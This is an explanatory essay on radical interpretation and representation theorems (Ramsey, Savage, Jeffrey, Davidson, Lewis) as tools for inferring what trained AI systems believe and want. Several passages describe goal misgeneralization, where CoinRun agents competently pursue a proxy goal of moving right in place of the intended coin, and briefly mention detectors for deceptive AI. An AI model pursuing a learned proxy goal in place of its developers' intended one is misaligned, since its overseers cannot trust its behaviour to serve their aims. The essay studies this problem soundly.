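# Radical interpretation and the joint attribution of beliefs and goals to AI systems

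## What is the problem in saying what a trained system wants?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, what it desires and what its words mean, from evidence that does not presuppose any of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson named the task in 1973, and David Lewis gave its standard statement a year later. The task is difficult because behaviour depends on belief and desire together. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. An observer who knows only that he left it cannot infer what he expects without assuming something about what he likes, or the reverse. Belief–desire holism is the view that, for this reason, nobody can attribute a belief or a desire on its own.

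The same difficulty arises with artificial intelligence. Engineers who train a neural network want to know what its goals are, preferably before it does something they did not foresee. They can watch it act, but they can infer its goals from its actions only if they already know how it represents the world, and they do not.

### The basic terms

Belief and desire are attitudes to propositions, which can be true or false. Someone who believes that it is hot outside and someone who desires that it be hot outside have different attitudes to the same proposition, and they will act differently. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts an AI system that believes a war has broken out with one that has a war as its goal.

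Beliefs and wants both come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, so someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and it is meaningful only relative to the agent's other wants. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change what the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action will lead to that outcome. On the usual account, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

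Whether an AI system has beliefs and desires in the full sense is controversial, since people usually take these to be states of a mind. "Goal" and "model" are less loaded words, as Chalmers notes, and they fit even a thermostat, which registers that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. A goal, in this sense, is whatever a system's behaviour is directed at. A world model is its internal representation of how things are and of what its actions will do. A system's safety depends on both. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) gives the example of a drone that has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza but sets it down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address.

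### What training leaves unwritten

Anyone can read a thermostat's goal off its dial, but a neural network has no equivalent. It is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. When the outputs are actions, the network is a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. Nobody writes the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function, which scores actions in situations, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

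The reward function, whether ordinary code or a second network, is part of the training apparatus, and the trained policy need not have it as a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) stresses that optimising a reward does not guarantee a model that pursues that reward, because the model may instead pursue a proxy that correlated with it throughout training. The paper draws an analogy with humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who mostly care about food, love and other things that used to lead to descendants.

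Language models go through more stages of training. A base model learns to predict the next word or word-fragment in a large body of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. Levine adds that, more recently, developers also train models to have a certain character and to solve mathematical and coding problems with checkable answers. Every stage changes the weights, but none adds an explicit statement of what the finished system wants. The network also learns its world model, which nobody designs.

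### A fork and a coin

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where only one branch leads to a coin, and the agent always turns left. What does it want?

An assignment is a complete pairing of beliefs with desires or goals, offered as an interpretation of one agent. On one assignment, the agent is a seeker, with utility 1 for getting the coin, utility 0 for missing it, and credence 0.9 that the coin is on the left. Turning left then has an expected utility of 0.9, and turning right 0.1. On another assignment, the agent is an avoider, with utility −1 for getting the coin, utility 0 for missing it, and credence 0.9 that the coin is on the right. Turning left now has an expected utility of −0.1, because there is a one in ten chance that the coin is there, and turning right has −0.9. Both assignments predict a left turn, and on both its expected utility is 0.8 higher than that of a right turn.

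The tie holds for any utility and credence. Let *u* be the utility of getting the coin, with missing it at 0, and *p* the credence that it lies on the left. Left is worth *pu* and right is worth (1 − *p*)*u*, so left beats right by (2*p* − 1)*u*. The choice depends only on this product. Reversing both the agent's desire, by changing the sign of *u*, and its belief, by swapping *p* for 1 − *p*, leaves the product unchanged. Since the zero of utility is arbitrary, we can also add 1 to all the avoider's utilities, which makes its two branches worth 0.9 and 0.1, exactly like the seeker's. If the agent sometimes errs, but less often when more is at stake, the two assignments also predict the same error rate.

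The observer at the fork doesn't know whether the agent wants the coin or which side it expects the coin to be on, but knowing one would be enough to infer the other from its left turn. If the agent wants the coin, the turn shows that it thinks the coin is more likely to be on the left. If it thinks the coin is on the left, the turn shows that it wants the coin.

In both stories so far, the agent chooses well given its beliefs and goals. In a third, the agent wants the coin and has credence 0.9 that it lies on the right, but turns left because the step that compares the two branches is faulty. Researchers call whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's errors and biases, a planner, and this agent's planner takes the worse option.

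| Assignment | Utility of the coin | Credence that it is on the left | Value of left | Value of right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | takes the higher value |
| Avoider | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | takes the higher value |
| Bungler | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | takes the lower value |

The bungler is less contrived than it looks, because a planner can fail in one kind of situation and work in the rest. An agent that failed like this everywhere would not get far in training, but an observer who has seen only the fork cannot tell whether the agent's planning failed there. The agent's belief, goal and competence are therefore all unknown to an observer who has seen only one turn.

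Programs that infer beliefs and goals from behaviour usually assume that the agent is competent. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that jointly infers an agent's desire, belief and goal from its path. The method assumes that agents take something close to the shortest path to their goal, since strongly irrational movement would break the link between intention and behaviour. It also draws beliefs and goals from lists fixed in advance. During training, the simulator supplies the correct values of all three variables, which nobody has for a network whose goals are in doubt.

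A system with a false belief and a system with a bad goal can act alike now but differently once circumstances change, and they need different remedies. A better model of the world will usually help the first system, but it can make the second more dangerous because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

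### Putting the coin in plain view

We could try to tell the seeker from the avoider by removing the uncertainty. We would put the coin on the left branch, well lit and with nothing in front of it, and see whether the agent goes towards it. If it turns right, surely it does not want the coin.

That inference tacitly assumes that the agent registers the coin, meaning that it has a credence near 1 that the coin is on the left. This is an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and the test was supposed to avoid such assumptions. An agent that wants coins will also turn right if it fails to detect the coin on the left and has learned to expect coins on the right.

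Langosco and colleagues ran something close to this test in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), one trained agent ends up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind the agent.

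Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned the goal of moving right. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong end. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system can't act competently in the new setting. Yet when they introduce the example, they write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new position, and an agent that doesn't recognize the coin could still have the goal they intended.

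Their further experiments count against one rival explanation but do not settle whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it without valuing it. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which counts against the idea that it was heading for the wall. They also examined the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Either failure would produce that result. Varying the coin's position during training helps. Agents went for the coin far more often when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough for agents to find them anywhere. But varied positions can train a network both to detect coins in new places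 and to pursue them, so the improvement does not show which of the two had been missing.

The wrong-goal reading is still the more natural one. On the rival reading, the agent wants the coin, and we can explain why it stays at a wall with no coin only by adding that it fails to learn from what is in front of it, which is a failure of competence. However, the formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose does not compare the two readings. In its most common version, the probability that an agent pursuing reward function *R* follows a given path grows exponentially with the path's reward under *R*. Because the formula has no term for mistaken beliefs, it tends to classify an agent that looks for the coin with a wrong map as an agent with a different goal.

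### Starting from scratch with Karl

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two allow a fair guess at the third. Biologists can assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer from its actions what it believes about the food or the predator. There is no such list of drives for language models, and their apparent beliefs shift with the prompt, so observers can rely only on the models' actions.

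Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks the reader to imagine getting to know a man called Karl, starting with no knowledge of his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words. The interpreter has every physical fact about Karl, down to the particles he consists of, along with his physical history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis states the task as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains that the one restriction on the facts given to Lewis's interpreter is that they must be stated without mentioning anything mental or any meaning.

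Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how, and how far, the physical facts settle what Karl believes and desires. He did not intend interpretation as a practical task. It is more feasible for a neural network, because engineers can record all of its weights and internal activity, and Chalmers has proposed a research programme on that basis. But a network is harder to interpret in another respect. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had put the question too individualistically, as if Karl were a unique being. Karl is human, and interpreters know a good deal about humans. It is much less clear what kind of thing a newly trained network is, or what is true of things of that kind.

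Davidson had already argued, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), that an interpreter must work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, because evidence for either cannot presuppose detailed knowledge of the other. Lewis preferred to settle the complete system of beliefs and desires first, and to treat Karl's speech at that stage as more behaviour to explain. On Lewis's approach, a chatbot's statement that it wants to help is one more output that the beliefs and desires attributed to it must explain.

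The interpreter relies mainly on two constraints at this stage. Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's actions maximize expected utility, given the beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes to him. At the fork this excludes the bungler, but both the seeker and the avoider satisfy it. The principle of charity tells an interpreter to prefer assignments on which the agent is largely rational and largely right. If the coin is in fact on the left, charity favours the seeker over the avoider, because only the seeker's belief is correct. This verdict is only as reliable as the presumption that the agent is right about where the coin is, and the CoinRun agents went wrong precisely in levels where the coin had been moved from the position it always had in training.

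## How can belief and desire be measured together from choices?

A single choice cannot show both what an agent wants and what it expects, but a large enough set of choices might. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, explained how in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. In his method, an observer finds choices in which the agent's credences drop out of the calculation, uses them to measure its utilities, and then works out its credences from its other choices. Ramsey's account is brief, and he rarely gives his reasons. *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs the procedure and supplies the missing reasons.

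### Ramsey's procedure

The observer starts with the agent's preferences among outcomes and gambles. An outcome is something the agent could have for certain. A gamble has the form "A if *p*, otherwise B", where A and B are outcomes and *p* is a proposition that the agent may be unsure of. The observer learns only which of two options the agent prefers, or that it is indifferent between them, not how strong the preference is.

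The branches of the fork are gambles of this kind. Turning left gets the agent the coin if the coin is on the left and nothing otherwise, and turning right swaps the two prizes. The difference in value between the branches was the product of two factors, one depending on the agent's credence and the other on how much it wanted the coin. Ramsey looks for two gambles with swapped prizes between which the agent is indifferent, so that this product is zero. If the agent clearly prefers one prize to the other, the factor that depends on credence must be zero.

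Suppose the agent prefers a concert ticket to nothing, and let *N* be the proposition that a certain tree has an even number of leaves. The observer offers a choice between "the ticket if *N*, otherwise nothing" and "nothing if *N*, otherwise the ticket". If *x* is the agent's credence in *N*, the first gamble is worth more than the second by

(2*x* − 1) × (u(ticket) − u(nothing)).

If the agent is indifferent, *x* must be 1/2. The observer has measured one credence exactly, without knowing how much the agent likes concerts.

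This works only if the agent doesn't care about *N* for its own sake. If it loved even numbers, or enjoyed concerts more when trees had an even number of leaves, the ticket would be worth different amounts in the two gambles and would no longer cancel out. Ramsey therefore requires *N* to be ethically neutral. On Elliott's reading, this means any outcome compatible with both *N* and its negation is equally good for the agent whether *N* is true or false.

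With a neutral proposition *N* of credence 1/2, the observer can build a utility scale. The ticket gets utility 1 and nothing gets utility 0, though both numbers are arbitrary. Any prize that the agent finds exactly as good as "the ticket if *N*, otherwise nothing" has utility 0.5. A gamble on *N* between that prize and nothing has utility 0.25, and a gamble between that prize and the ticket has utility 0.75. The observer can keep halving the intervals to make the scale as fine as they like. If the agent ranks a book below the 0.5 prize and above the 0.25 gamble, the book's utility lies between those values, and finer comparisons narrow the range until the observer can put it at 0.3.

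More generally, suppose the agent is indifferent between "A if *N*, otherwise D" and "B if *N*, otherwise C". Because both halves of each gamble carry the same weight, u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Choices between such gambles therefore show when two differences in utility are equal, which a ranking of outcomes from best to worst cannot show.

Credences come last. Let *H* be the proposition that the home team wins tonight, and suppose the agent is indifferent between the book for certain and "the ticket if *H*, otherwise nothing". If *x* is now its credence in *H*, then 0.3 = *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0, so the agent has credence 0.3 in a home win. For any prizes A and B, and any outcome X that is exactly as good as the gamble between them,

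*x* = (u(X) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale does not affect this ratio. *H* need not be neutral, but Ramsey adds in a footnote that A must then include the truth of *H* and B its falsity. If the agent supports the home team, the observer has to measure the utilities of "the ticket and a win" and "nothing and a defeat", rather than those of "the ticket" and "nothing".

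### What Ramsey takes for granted

The procedure gives consistent answers only if the agent's preferences meet several conditions. Indifference must be transitive, so that an agent indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is indifferent between A and C. Equality of differences in value must be transitive too. Between any two outcomes there must be another exactly halfway in value, which requires infinitely many outcomes. No outcome may be infinitely better than another. The measured credence in *H* must be the same whichever prizes the observer uses.

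Ramsey stated eight axioms along these lines and claimed, without proof, that they guarantee a utility scale that is unique except for its zero and unit. A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some credences and utilities. Ramsey defended his axioms partly on grounds of consistency. In passages quoted in Flaten's *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation* (2020), he says that the choices of someone who violated them would depend on the form in which the options were offered, and that a cunning bettor could make such a person lose no matter what happened.

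Ramsey also assumed that people roughly maximise expected utility. Elliott reports that Ramsey admitted this psychology was "now universally discarded" but thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, much as Newtonian mechanics is useful although it is false. This assumption rules out the bungler at the fork.

Philosophers have questioned whether any proposition is ethically neutral. Jordan Howard Sobel considered the proposition that Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care about Quayle's hair, but he would care in possible worlds where he had bet money on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compares worlds that differ only in the number of hairs, with the payouts of any bets held fixed. But to make sense of two worlds differing in only one respect, Ramsey relied on logical atomism, the theory that all facts are built up from simple, independent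 facts, which few philosophers now accept. Elliott's own theorems keep the rest of Ramsey's approach and avoid any problematic use of neutral propositions, so the objection does not seem fatal.

Making the offers is a harder problem. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince the subject of it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that convincing someone of this would drastically change the beliefs being measured. Richard Bradley has suggested asking subjects to choose as if the options were real. This may help with people, but the subject still has to understand what is on offer. Ramsey's procedure would immediately distinguish the seeker from the avoider by offering a choice between the coin and no coin, but nobody could make that offer to the agents in CoinRun, which may not even have registered the coin.

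### Savage's theorem and the umbrella

The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known representation theorem in 1954, without using neutral propositions. His agent is unsure which state the world is in, such as rain or dry, and chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Every such assignment counts as an act, however odd. If the agent prefers a bet on rain to a bet on dry weather with the same prize, it thinks rain is more likely. With enough states to compare, these judgments determine a number for each credence. Savage's axioms guarantee a single set of credences, and utilities that are unique except for their zero and unit.

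If an agent's choices obey Savage's axioms, his theorem proves that they have only one representation of a particular form, in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. Representations of other forms may fit the same choices, so the theorem is consistent with the fork example, where many assignments of beliefs and desires fitted the same behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems all use utilities of this form, and so cannot correctly represent agents who value an outcome differently in different states, as people arguably do.

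Without that restriction, the credences can be almost anything. Each state's contribution to an act's expected utility is the credence in that state multiplied by the utility of the act's outcome there, so doubling the credence and halving the utility leaves the contribution unchanged. The same method works for any other set of positive credences that add up to 1. If each utility u in a state becomes u × P/P′, where P is the original credence in that state and P′ is the new one, every act keeps its expected utility and all preferences between acts stay the same.

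| Assignment | Option | Utility in rain | Utility in dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.5 rain, 0.5 dry | Umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| | No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Credences 0.8 rain, 0.2 dry | Umbrella | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| | No umbrella | 0 | 25 | 5 |

On the first assignment, the agent takes the umbrella even though it thinks rain is no more likely than dry weather. On the second, it is fairly sure it will rain and cares a lot about what happens if it stays dry.

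Describing outcomes more finely doesn't remove the problem. Savage could answer that carrying an umbrella is really two outcomes, staying dry in rain and carrying something useless in dry weather, and that a careful observer would keep dividing outcomes until each was worth the same whatever the weather. But suppose the agent is indifferent between winning ten pounds if it rains and winning ten pounds if it doesn't. Savage infers a credence of 0.5 in rain, but the agent could instead have a credence of 0.8 in rain and value money four times as much on dry days. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and it does so on both explanations. Savage must also assume that ten pounds matters equally in rain and in dry weather, which no choice between acts can test.

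New evidence does not help either, if both assignments agree on how strongly it supports rain. Suppose the agent hears a forecast that is twice as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. Its credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on the first assignment, and from 0.8 to 8/9 on the second. On both assignments, the umbrella is then worth twice as much as going without it.

The two assignments do differ on what the agent would do if it could choose the weather. With an umbrella in hand, it would choose rain on the first assignment, where rain is worth 8 and dry weather 4, and dry weather on the second, where dry weather is worth 10 and rain 5. Savage's agent never gets that choice, because its acts do not affect the state of the world. Ramsey's imaginary experimenter can offer it, which is an advantage of his version because his neutrality condition is about exactly such choices. Engineers can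 also set the weather in a simulated environment, although they still need some way to let the agent choose it knowingly.

### Jeffrey's theory without gambles

Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), attached both credences and utilities to propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the representation theorem. Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its desirability. It is roughly how good the news would be that the proposition was true, averaged over the ways in which it could be true. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection that includes his 1980 essay on the subject, gives the central axiom. For propositions *s* and *t* that cannot both be true, and that do not both have probability 0,

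prob(*s* or *t*) × des(*s* or *t*) = prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(*t*) × des(*t*).

The axiom makes the desirability of "*s* or *t*" an average of the desirabilities of *s* and *t*, weighted by their probabilities, and so links credence to desirability without any gambles. A tautology such as "*s* or not *s*" is no news, so Jeffrey gives it desirability 0. The axiom then requires prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not *s*) × des(not *s*) = 0. Suppose a candidate would be mildly pleased to hear that she had passed an exam, with desirability 1, and very upset to hear that she had failed, with desirability −3. Her credence that she passed must then be 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. News of a pass would please her only mildly because she already expected it.

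Credences follow from desirabilities in this way, but the preferences do not determine the desirabilities as tightly as in Savage's theory. Given one pair of functions that fits an agent's preferences, another is

prob′ = prob × (*c* × des + *d*)

des′ = (*a* × des + *b*) / (*c* × des + *d*).

The constants must meet three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, so that des′ rises with des and the preference order stays the same. Second, *c* × des + *d* must be positive for every proposition that has a desirability, or some credences would become zero or negative. Third, *c* × des + *d* must equal 1 for the tautology, so that its credence is still 1. The new pair obeys Jeffrey's axiom because the axiom requires only that prob and prob × des add up over incompatible propositions. Both prob′ and prob′ × des′ are linear combinations of those two quantities, so they add up too.

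Take a proposition X and its negation Y, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.

| Proposition | prob | des | prob′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Y | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| X or Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent prefers X to the tautology and the tautology to Y under both assignments. It thinks X and Y are equally likely under the first assignment, and X is three times as likely as Y under the second. Its preferences give no reason to favour one assignment over the other.

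The range of possible credences depends on how high and how low desirability can go. If the agent distinguishes nothing finer than X and Y, *c* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the credence in X can be anything between 0 and 1. If some ways for X or Y to come true have desirabilities close to 10 and −10, *c* must lie between about −0.1 and 0.1, and the credence in X between about 0.45 and 0.55. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be 0 and the credences are unique. Some comparisons stay the same under every permitted change. For example, the ratio between the credences of two equally desirable propositions is fixed, because each change multiplies both credences by the same number.

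Davidson called this looseness "conceptually and practically appropriate", and compared it to the way an interpreter can change the meanings attributed to a speaker's words by making compensating changes in the speaker's beliefs. He thought that kind of indeterminacy no more troublesome than being able to weigh things in grams or in ounces. The comparison with weight does not fit Jeffrey's case well, because going from grams to ounces keeps every ratio between weights the same, while going from the first assignment to the second turns even odds on X into three to one.

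### Davidson's unified theory

All these methods assume that the observer knows which options the agent is choosing between. Experimenters describe the options in words, and descriptions they regard as equivalent can produce different choices. Flaten illustrates this with a well-known study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred the certain option to a one in three chance of saving everyone when it was described as 200 people being saved, but most preferred the gamble when it was described as 400 people dying. An observer who assumes that both descriptions mean the same to the subject will find these choices inconsistent.

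The problem is worse for a radical interpreter, who doesn't yet know what any of the agent's words mean. Someone who cannot understand Karl, Lewis's imaginary subject, cannot offer him a gamble such as a ticket if the home team wins. Jeffrey's theory replaces gambles with preferences between propositions, but a proposition is what a sentence means, so an interpreter who knows which propositions Karl is choosing between has already interpreted him. Davidson solved this by applying Jeffrey's mathematics to uninterpreted sentences. The basic evidence is that Karl would rather have one sentence true than another, together with the events in the world that cause that preference.

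Jeffrey's formulas apply to such sentences because the formulas depend only on how sentences are built up with "and", "or" and "not". If the interpreter can find the words for these in Karl's language, she can do the rest of the calculation. Davidson's way of finding them relies on a consequence of Jeffrey's axiom. A sentence and its negation cannot both be better news than a tautology, or both be worse, because the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability, must equal the tautology's desirability.

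Suppose Karl's language has a word, written here as a vertical stroke, that joins two sentences into a longer one. If the stroke means "not both", then *s*|*s* means that *s* is false. A combination such as (*t*|*u*)|((*t*|*u*)|(*t*|*u*)) is then true whatever *t* and *u* mean, because it says that a certain sentence and its negation are not both true. The interpreter can test this reading using only Karl's preferences. If Karl prefers *s* to the long combination, he must not also prefer *s*|*s* to it, and if he prefers the long combination to *s*, he must not also prefer it to *s*|*s*. According to Davidson, if this holds for all sentences, and the desirability of *s*|*s* is not the same for every *s*, the stroke can only mean "not both". Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from "not both" alone, so the interpreter can then identify those words too.

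At that point the interpreter can work out a desirability and a credence for every sentence, as far as Jeffrey's theory fixes them, but still does not know what most of the sentences mean. The interpreter may know that Karl is 80 percent confident of a sentence without knowing whether it is about rain or rabbits. By observing which of Karl's credences change together, the interpreter can learn what he treats as evidence for what. Events around Karl also change his credences, which connects some sentences to things the interpreter can see. The interpreter then looks for a theory that derives the conditions under which each sentence is true from the sentence's parts, assuming that Karl's beliefs are largely consistent and largely like the interpreter's own.

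Davidson admits that preferring one sentence true to another is already a complicated psychological attitude, so he doesn't claim to derive the mind from purely physical facts. An interpreter may also be wrong about which sentence Karl prefers true, but Davidson thinks the interpreter would discover the mistake because the theory would then "yield nothing intelligible". That is a fair expectation for a person, whose attitudes Davidson takes to be richly structured and mostly coherent. But a trained network's preferences may not obey the axioms at all, so an unintelligible result could equally mean that the network has no such structure to find.

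### Do representation theorems describe real attitudes?

Even if an agent's preferences obey the axioms perfectly, it doesn't follow that the agent has the credences and utilities in the representation. Meacham and Weisberg observe that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty without changing his preferences. Holmes is now confident that a certain action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her endangered, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

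Lyle Zynda had raised a related difficulty in 2000. The credences we attribute to an agent depend on the rule we assume for combining them with utilities, and different credences with a different rule can produce the same choices. We could replace every credence *x* by 9*x* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and have the agent subtract 1 and divide by 9 before weighing each utility. An agent with credence 0.3 in a home win then has degree of belief 3.7 in it and 7.3 in its negation, and makes exactly the same choices. These numbers do not obey the laws of probability. If we still prefer ordinary probabilities, it is because they give a simpler description, since the agent's choices fit both equally well.

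Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) attack the link between credence and preference by imagining a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk may be quite sure that the sun will rise tomorrow, but no gamble could reveal this, because he doesn't care what he wins. In Ramsey's swapped gambles, the factor containing the utilities is always zero for the monk, whatever his credence. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it by preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also denies that the probabilities constructed from preferences have to match an agent's degrees of belief. He prefers to justify credences separately and derive norms for preference from them.

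One reply is that Holmes's condition is impossible, because having a credence partly consists in being disposed to act on it. Meacham and Weisberg expect this reply and answer that it relies on an assumption that is not part of the theorem. They argue that if the assumption is empirical, the evidence is against it, since people often give in to temptation against their own judgment, and many would leave a room rather than brush a cockroach off the desk, even though they know it is harmless. If the assumption is not empirical, they argue, the resulting account of credence and utility is uninteresting.

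One can also give up the claim about psychology. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this view, it is less clear that there is any hidden fact that the theorem could misrepresent. Meacham and Weisberg reply that even someone who regards credences as useful fictions has to account for the evidence about how people behave, and much of their evidence is about behaviour.

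Their objections are strongest against the claim that preferences alone fix what an agent believes and wants. Lewis did not claim that, and his interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including any blow to the head. An interpreter who knows the agent's history can use it to decide between assignments that fit the agent's choices equally well. If it rained on about half the days the umbrella carrier has experienced, a credence of 0.5 in rain fits its evidence much better than 0.8 does. This gives the interpreter a reason to prefer the first assignment, and no further choice between acts could have supplied that reason.

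## What does the principle of charity require of an interpreter?

An interpreter who assigns the umbrella carrier a credence of 0.5 in rain, because it has rained on about half the days in his experience, assumes that his credences follow his evidence. His choices between acts could not establish this. The principle of charity makes this kind of assumption a general rule, but philosophers disagree about what the rule should be. Some think the interpreter should attribute true beliefs wherever possible, others think she should attribute reasonable ones, and Timothy Williamson thinks she should attribute as much knowledge as possible. These rules lead to much the same interpretation of ordinary people in familiar surroundings, but to quite different interpretations of an agent whose experience has misled it.

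### Why Davidson needs charity

Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, traces the principle to N. L. Wilson, who introduced it in 1959 with a puzzle about names. A man called Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the Latin ablative absolute, and was married to Boudica. Nobody fits all five descriptions. Wilson advised taking the name to refer to whoever makes the most of Charles's sentences true, which is Julius Caesar, with four. W. V. Quine then used the idea as a check on translation. He thought that if a translation manual has a whole people asserting contradictions, the translator has more likely made a mistake than discovered a nation of illogical speakers.

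Davidson needs the principle for a more basic reason. Suppose a speaker says "Gavagai", Quine's example, whenever a rabbit runs past. She may mean that there is a rabbit and believe that there is one, or she may mean that there is a cat and regularly mistake rabbits for cats. Both explanations predict the same utterances, because whether she holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*).

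Ellis points out in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that the solution comes from Ramsey. Ramsey found gambles in which the agent's credences cancelled out, so he could measure its utilities. Davidson removes belief as an unknown by assuming that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in her place. The interpreter sees a rabbit, assumes that the speaker believes there is a rabbit, and concludes that "Gavagai" means that there is a rabbit. The interpreter can revise this later, attributing some errors to the speaker if assuming she is right everywhere makes nonsense of the rest of what she says and does.

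Davidson's charity has two parts, which the Encyclopedia calls coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the speaker's attitudes to fit together logically. Davidson includes this because he thinks a creature whose attitudes showed no logical order would have no thoughts to interpret, not because he is estimating the speaker's intelligence. Correspondence requires the speaker to agree with the truth as the interpreter sees it, since the interpreter has no other view of the truth to go by. It applies mostly to sentences about things in plain sight, like rabbits. The further a belief is from anything observable, the more ways there are for a sensible speaker to get it wrong. A conspiracy theorist may be coherent and still disagree with the interpreter on many topics.

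Siantonas finds two reasons for charity in Davidson's work. One is that we have no reason to treat something as a believer if it shows no tendency to be right. The other is that a mistake can be about something in particular only against a background of true beliefs. Someone who says there is milk in the fridge may be wrong about the milk. But if she also denies that fridges are cold and that there is one in the house, it becomes doubtful that she is talking about a fridge.

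Davidson took this so far that he doubted whether anyone had ever believed the earth to be flat. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against people who did, and that the belief was not especially unreasonable until someone had good evidence against it, such as the different stars visible from distant places. Davidson partly accepted that a false belief can be the sensible one to hold, and wrote of optimising agreement as well as maximising it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his interpreter should attribute a false belief whenever that is more reasonable given what she knows about the speaker.

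### Lewis's six constraints

In 1974, Lewis proposed six constraints on interpreting a person he called Karl. Two govern Karl's beliefs and desires, and four involve his language. Lewis warned that some of the constraints might be redundant and that he might have missed others.

The Rationalization Principle, the constraint on rationality, requires Karl's behaviour to maximise expected utility. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movement, such as the path of Karl's fingers. Signing a cheque is excluded because describing the movement that way already interprets Karl. The principle allows Karl to believe or want anything, as long as his attitudes are coherent enough for the interpreter to compare expected utilities.

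Lewis's Principle of Charity limits the content of the attitudes. Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in experience to a crude one that would give Karl our beliefs and desires wherever possible. A single inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, must be able to produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. A single set of basic values must also be able to produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. The interpreter should therefore ascribe to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. "Roughly" leaves room for the effects of upbringing, which may have taught Karl to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel.

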